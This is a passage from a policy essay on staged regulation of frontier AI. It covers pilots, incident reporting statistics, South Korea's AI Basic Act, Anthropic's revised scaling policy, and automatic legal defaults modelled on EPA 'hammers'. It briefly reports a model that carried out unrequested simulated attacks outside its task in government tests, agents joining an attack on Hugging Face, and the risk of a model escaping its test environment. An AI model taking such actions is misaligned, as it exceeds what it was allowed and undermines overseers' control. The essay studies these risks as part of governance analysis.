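None of the European, British or American schemes therefore suits a frontier model as a whole, but they are better suited to a single use of one. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has announced two schemes of this kind. In the first, described in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026), it plans to examine how to evaluate and regulate digital mental health products. The second, announced in June (MHRA, 2026), will start with up to five AI approaches to predicting how medicines behave in the body and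 whether they cause harm. Regulators in these trials know which task they are watching and which harms to look for. They may learn whether a chatbot responds safely to a suicidal patient, but not whether the model behind it can help a hacker.

### Release to selected users

Developers have run pilots of their own, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026. In September OpenAI started GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organisations, but it planned to include paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is too little time to learn much from use. The restriction on Astra's full cyber capabilities was more like a pilot. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would limit them to a small group of testers.

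A limited release gives defenders a head start, and the developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong. But the developer holds most of the usage records and each partner sees only its own work, so regulators and researchers depend on what the developer and its partners decide to tell them.

In 2026, outsiders learned about the two models largely from testers. AISI tested Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on weakly defended networks, and it tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

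That finding is important, but it comes from a simulation. To judge what the pilots themselves showed, outsiders would need to know how many people used each model and for which tasks, how many security flaws they found and repaired, and how often the model exceeded its instructions. A law could require developers to publish these figures, with sensitive details removed, before they widen access.

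Even full records would come from unusual users. Like the FCA, developers choose participants who are likely to do well, in this case organisations with security staff and good reasons to be careful. If these users cause no trouble, that is weak evidence of what criminals or a careless small business would do. A fault that careful users run into is much more informative, because less careful ones will probably run into it too.

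### Why incident counts mislead

Monitoring after general release covers the users that a pilot leaves out. The number of reports that officials receive is

reports = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents reported

so a change in any of these will change the total. The total also depends on what counts as an incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which one company might record as a single incident and another as 700. California's definition might not cover it at all. Without a common definition, the company that reports most conscientiously may look the most dangerous.

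A duty to report matters because a company with a bad record has good reason to keep quiet. News coverage is a poor substitute for required reports. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on OECD research to argue that incidents in the media can give early warning but do not measure total harm, since media attention varies by subject and over time.

Here is an invented example in which a reporting law takes effect at the start of the second year.

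| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 million | 100 million |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Share reported | 25% | 50% |
| Reports received | 50 | 100 |
| Reports per million sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Actual incidents per million sessions | 4 | 2 |

Suppose people use a model twice as much as they did the year before, but the number of incidents stays the same. Each session is then half as risky. If companies also report twice the share of incidents, reports double, and a newspaper could easily conclude that AI has become twice as dangerous. Dividing reports by use corrects only part of this mistake, because the rate is one report per million sessions in both years, which makes the risk look unchanged. To see that the risk has fallen, officials also need to know what share of incidents companies report.

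Auditors could estimate that share by searching a random sample of usage records. If they found 40 incidents in the second year and the company had already reported 20 of them, they would put the share at 50%. Dividing the 100 reports by 0.5 gives the correct total of 200. The estimate would be too low if the incidents auditors find most easily are also the ones companies are most likely to report, but it would still be much better than the raw count. Regulators who punish companies whenever reports rise would only encourage them to report less.

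Some harms never produce an incident to count. Xavier's examples include job disruption and institutions slowly becoming dependent on AI. Officials need surveys and employment data to detect these harms.

Incident reports are also least useful for a catastrophe, because the first report may arrive after the damage is done. This is why British MPs want developers to report near misses as well, according to the Society for Computers & Law. If a model nearly escapes its test environment, a report of the near miss can warn officials while they can still act.

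### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea has tried to learn from a binding law by promising a grace period before anyone is fined under it. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) describes the grace period as one year, while The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that it will last at least a year and that officials may extend it.

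The act requires companies to label AI-generated content, meet extra duties for "high-impact" uses in fields such as energy and finance, and manage the safety of "high-performance" models, which the law identifies partly by training compute. Large foreign companies must also appoint a local representative, a rule that initially applied to OpenAI and Google, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

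The EU and California already had safety duties for frontier models in force, so Korean officials' claim that theirs were a world first is doubtful. Korea's penalties are far lighter than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about half a minute. A company pays it only if it ignores an order to correct a breach.

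Small companies still objected. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance asked, "why do we have to be the first to do this?" (The News International, *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*). The government responded with a support desk and advice on which systems the law covers. In October, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised this emphasis on guidance as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). The praise is welcome feedback from a company that sells AI services, but it is not evidence that the law made anyone safer.

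The first year could not have produced much evidence of that kind. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model anywhere met the high-performance criteria and that no domestic service counted as high-impact. Two of the law's three parts so applied to almost nobody at first, and most of what officials could learn was about labels.

They also gave up one of the best ways of learning. The Korea Herald reports that the government would not carry out fact-finding investigations or impose sanctions during the grace period. The government could have suspended only the fines and kept checking whether companies complied. Instead it hears mainly from companies that ask for help, which are probably not the ones most likely to break the rules. The EU's experience with summaries of training content suggests that this can hide a lot of non-compliance.

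South Korea can start imposing fines in late January 2027 at the earliest. Officials say that whether it extends the grace period will depend on international standards and market conditions, neither of which measures how well companies complied during the first year.

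## What keeps a staged approach from becoming a delay?

South Korea's officials can extend their grace period without first checking whether companies obey the law. The first stage of any staged approach, whether a pilot, a study or voluntary testing, can drag on like this if nobody has to end it. Legislators can prevent much of this delay through eight choices about how they write the plan.

### Eight choices

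The first choice is to give officials a legal right of access to the models they assess. Without one, a developer or a foreign government can interrupt their work, as happened to AISI in September 2026.

Naming a decision-maker in advance ensures that a worrying result reaches someone who has to respond. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. It borrows from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis and proposes a standing group of experts for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or the theft of a model. Each group would have its first steps written down before anything went wrong, though the design is untested.

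A fixed decision date stops a study from continuing just because one more result would be useful. Agreeing on triggers in advance prevents a new argument about what counts as enough evidence each time a result arrives. With triggers, people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree now on what to do if it does. A default rule determines what happens if the date passes without a decision, so that inaction doesn't automatically favour those who prefer the status quo.

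Independent evaluators reduce the risk that a developer, or an agency with a policy to defend, will shape the findings. But their independence achieves little if they can see only a small part of the model. Mehta would measure testing effort by multiplying the hours worked by a weight for independence and a weight for access. In the paper's illustrative figures, full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1 and ordinary use has a weight of 0.2, so a hundred hours of fully independent testing through the ordinary interface would count as 20.

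Evaluators need enough capacity that models don't wait in a queue or pass through unexamined. Having the rules expire or come up for review helps prevent them from staying in force after the evidence no longer supports them, as happened with the saccharin warning label.

The choices depend on one another. A date is only a target unless a default takes effect when the agency misses it, and if the agency is too small to meet its dates, the default will apply in most cases.

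### Where if-then commitments came from

AI companies wrote triggers for frontier models into their own policies before legislators put any into law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because models that would need them were still several generations away.

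The policy also required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In May 2024 the idea spread to the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and to say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

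The text also says that outsiders, or at least someone, should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons. Measured against the eight choices, the Seoul commitments had triggers but no independent decision-maker, and a company could rewrite any default.

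According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. These would have made it harder for a company to choose a threshold that suited it. More than two years later, British MPs found that companies were still setting their own thresholds.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The safety levels changed what Anthropic built. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the prospect of level 3 pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

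On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The first of its three main reasons was that test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

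Its second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Competition made all three problems worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

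The argument about competition is serious, since a pause by one company does little for the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had already handled them by adding safeguards whenever it could not rule out a danger, and it says that level 3 came at a reasonable cost. The old rule became hard to keep only when the next safeguards might be impossible, which would have meant a pause of unknown length. A pause would also protect the public most in that situation.

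Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company stops and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge before competition had tested it. One can see this as honesty about a promise it expected to break. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely take the harsher view that it broke its commitments, and that some of them consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Whichever view is fairer, a government that had postponed a law because of the pledge would have lost that protection without having any say.

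### What replaced it

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, and must match those safeguards. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards.

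Anthropic also promised public safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model of that power and omits information needed to judge the risk. These measures may produce better evidence than the old policy did, because the reports must explain how a model's abilities and safeguards fit together, but they do not oblige anyone to stop.

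In a later update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Sailors tie themselves to a mast to resist a temptation they expect later, so a commitment that the company can loosen when tempted loses most of its purpose.

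California's SB 53 would not have stopped the change. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the new state laws, and SB 53 lets the company weaken even that document if it publishes its reasons.

A legal trigger would remove much of the competitive problem, because it would bind every developer selling in the same market. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. A national law would still leave out some foreign rivals. If a necessary security method does not exist, a law cannot create it and can only decide who bears the burden in the meantime.

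### A default that applies by itself

American environmental law has used a tougher kind of commitment that lawyers call a hammer. If the regulator fails to act, a restriction begins automatically. Congress turned to hammers for hazardous waste after an ordinary deadline had failed.

In 1976, Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write standards for sites that handle hazardous waste. The agency missed the April 1978 deadline and was sued that autumn, according to the judge's order in Gesell (1982). Environmental Law Reporter's *Illinois v. Gorsuch* (1981) records that the court granted four extensions, then refused the agency's request for two more years. The deadline itself did not restrict the sites while the EPA was late.

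The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 added the missing consequence. The timetable in the U.S. Code ran from 8 November 1984. Burying solvents and dioxins became illegal after 24 months, unless the EPA decided that a ban on a particular method of disposal was unnecessary. A second group, including liquids with high levels of lead or mercury, followed after 32 months.

For the remaining listed wastes, the EPA had to rank the substances by hazard and volume and deal with the worst first.

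| Time after enactment | What the EPA had to finish | What happened to a waste if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 months | The first third of the list | Companies could use a landfill or surface pond only if it met the standards for new sites and they certified that they had no practical alternative |
| 55 months | Two-thirds | The same |
| 66 months | The whole list | A complete ban on land disposal |

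The EPA (1990) issued the last of its five planned rules on 8 May 1990, exactly 66 months after enactment. This contrasts sharply with the 1970s, but the hammer may not be the only reason, since Congress was also watching the agency much more closely.

Waste companies had little reason to hurry the EPA in 1978, but the hammer meant that by 1990 they needed a rule to avoid a complete ban. But a hammer can also create bad incentives. People who prefer the strict default gain if the agency is late, and a regulator who dislikes the default can avoid it by rushing out a weak rule.

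Hammers also strain the agency. Porter (1986), who then ran the programme at the EPA, counted 72 deadlines in the amendments, 58 of them within two and a half years. He said the automatic rules were usually much harsher than the agency's own.

The EPA made the task manageable by basing its standards on the best treatment already shown to work, so it didn't have to calculate an acceptable risk for every waste. It could revise the standards as new data arrived, and give companies up to two more years if no treatment plant had room for their waste. The last rule alone was still expected to cost industry $350 million to $440 million a year.

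Legal scholars disagree about how often to use such pressure. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) recommends strong defaults because companies have become so good at delaying or defeating agency rules in court. A company has less to gain from overturning a rule if a stricter one takes its place. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, would instead give agencies positive incentives to meet their deadlines.

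An AI law could copy the gradual design. If a regulator had not ruled on advanced hacking abilities by a set date, developers would have to limit those abilities to vetted users and apply the best safeguards already in use. If the regulator missed a second date, developers could not publish the weights of models with those abilities. This default would favour caution, unlike the one in the American AI Security Act, which lets a developer release its model when the review is late.

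The comparison is limited because treatments existed for most of the wastes. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a default ban could last for years, and legislators would face strong pressure to suspend it, as they did with saccharin.

### What a year does to a study

S. 2938 would give the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, which is roughly the pace of some recent estimates. That makes three doublings in 360 days:

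2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If the best model could complete a 12-hour task on the first of the 360 days, its successor could complete a 96-hour task on the last, an eightfold increase. Another six months of review and publication would raise the increase to about 23-fold. These figures depend on the doubling time. If it were eight months, the increase over the 360 days would be only about 2.8-fold. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with its laboratory studies of biological risk, which take so long that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

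Some findings would still hold a year later. If testers confirm that a model can break into a weakly defended network, its successors can probably do so too. Findings about people and institutions also last, such as how long hospitals take to patch their software or whether a developer's staff report near misses. Findings that a model could not do something go out of date first. Officials could therefore use long studies for what changes slowly and repeat short tests on each new model.

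Some rules also go out of date more easily than others. A duty to test every new model with current methods adjusts as models improve, while a fixed limit on task length has to be revised. A limit set relative to the best model keeps up with the frontier but can become too weak. For example, one of Mehta's risk scores multiplies a model's computing power by its autonomy and its reach, with autonomy and reach measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If the leading system became twice as autonomous, an older model's autonomy score would fall by half, even though that model could do as much damage as before.

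Speed also affects where a trigger should be. If officials need t months from a warning until protection is in place, and ability doubles every four months, the warning has to come at

dangerous level ÷ 2^(t/4)

An authority that can act in two months could wait until models reach about 71% of the dangerous level. One that needs a year would have to start at 12.5%. A legislature that needs two years would have to start at less than 2%, a threshold that many harmless models would also reach. Writing the response in advance allows a higher threshold, so it can reduce the burden on developers as well as the danger to the public.

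The formula works only if testers can measure how far a model is from being dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training. In one area, the company did not design its evaluations to establish this margin, and it admitted that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

### Four regimes compared

The table scores four arrangements on the eight choices. The scores for S. 2938 are based only on its text, because Congress has not passed it.

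| Choice | British voluntary testing | EU rules for frontier models | California's SB 53 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | No: developers must agree | Yes: the AI Office can demand documents and test models | Partly: the state receives reports but cannot demand a model | Yes: code, data and weights on request |
| Named decision-maker | No: AISI only advises | Yes: the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No: developers judge their own risks | Partly: the energy secretary recommends and Congress decides |
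| Fixed decision date | No: ministers have set none | Partly: duties had start dates, but rulings on models have no deadline | No: only reports have deadlines | Partly: the plan is due in 360 days, but Congress need not vote |
| Triggers agreed in advance | No: ministers have named no finding that would lead to a law | Partly: the code asks developers to define risk levels | Partly: developers set thresholds and may rewrite them | No: no test result leads to a restriction |
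| Default if nobody decides | No: release goes ahead | Partly: developers must reduce serious risks even without a ruling, but the model stays on sale | No: release goes ahead | No: release goes ahead once a developer has taken part |
| Independent evaluators | Yes: AISI is a public body | Partly: the code normally calls for outside testers, whom developers can choose | No: it requires no audit | Yes: government testers, with outside help where feasible |
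| Enough capacity | Yes for testing: over 100 technical staff | Partly: just over 40 safety staff in spring 2026 | No: the law creates no testing body | Unknown: the programme does not exist |
| Expiry or review | No: the voluntary period has no end date | Yes: the Commission must review the Act and can update the compute threshold | Partly: officials must recommend updated definitions yearly from 2027 | Yes: yearly updates, and expiry after seven years |

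The EU does best, mainly because it has both access and a body that can act. Britain has good testers, but nobody has to use their findings. The current US federal system would do worse than Britain's because CAISI has far less money and, as Mehta notes, no power to require incident reports.

None of the four has a full default, although one would be easy to write. Congress could add a clause to S. 2938 that brings a modest interim rule into force if Congress has not voted on the secretary's plan within six months. Passing the clause would be harder than writing it, because legislators would have to agree on the interim rule before seeing the results.

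### Do automatic triggers lock in bad measures?

That is the main objection to defaults and triggers, and Anthropic's history supports it. Under its 2023 policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help was a reason for level 3 safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further study. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed so often. If the first version had been a statute, every developer might have had to pay for safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

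The usual reply is to revise the triggers on a schedule. Xavier suggests a review every three or six months that also covers incidents and near misses. Mehta would revise the standard form for reporting dangers at least once a year, but adjust the safeguards using measurements from the past few weeks to few quarters, to match the pace of AI progress. If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and eightfold between annual ones, so a yearly review is probably too slow for a numerical threshold.

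But revising a standard can also be a way to avoid meeting it. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the change minor, and it may have been, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company that must meet the standard also rewrites it. Public regulators can backtrack too. Mehta describes how American officials tightened the system for designating risky financial institutions in 2023 and proposed reversing part of the change in 2026.

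A law could make the trigger harder to weaken while still allowing it to be updated. Someone other than the developers would revise it on fixed dates, and the old version would apply until a new one replaced it. The regulator could tighten the trigger quickly in an emergency but would have to publish evidence and invite objections before loosening it.

The consequence can also depend on how good the test is. A confirmed break-in to a real network could bring an immediate restriction. After a noisy score, a named official could instead have 30 days to decide how to respond, with a temporary limit on access taking effect if the official did nothing. After a false alarm, a developer would wait at most a month for an answer, provided the official had enough staff to give one.
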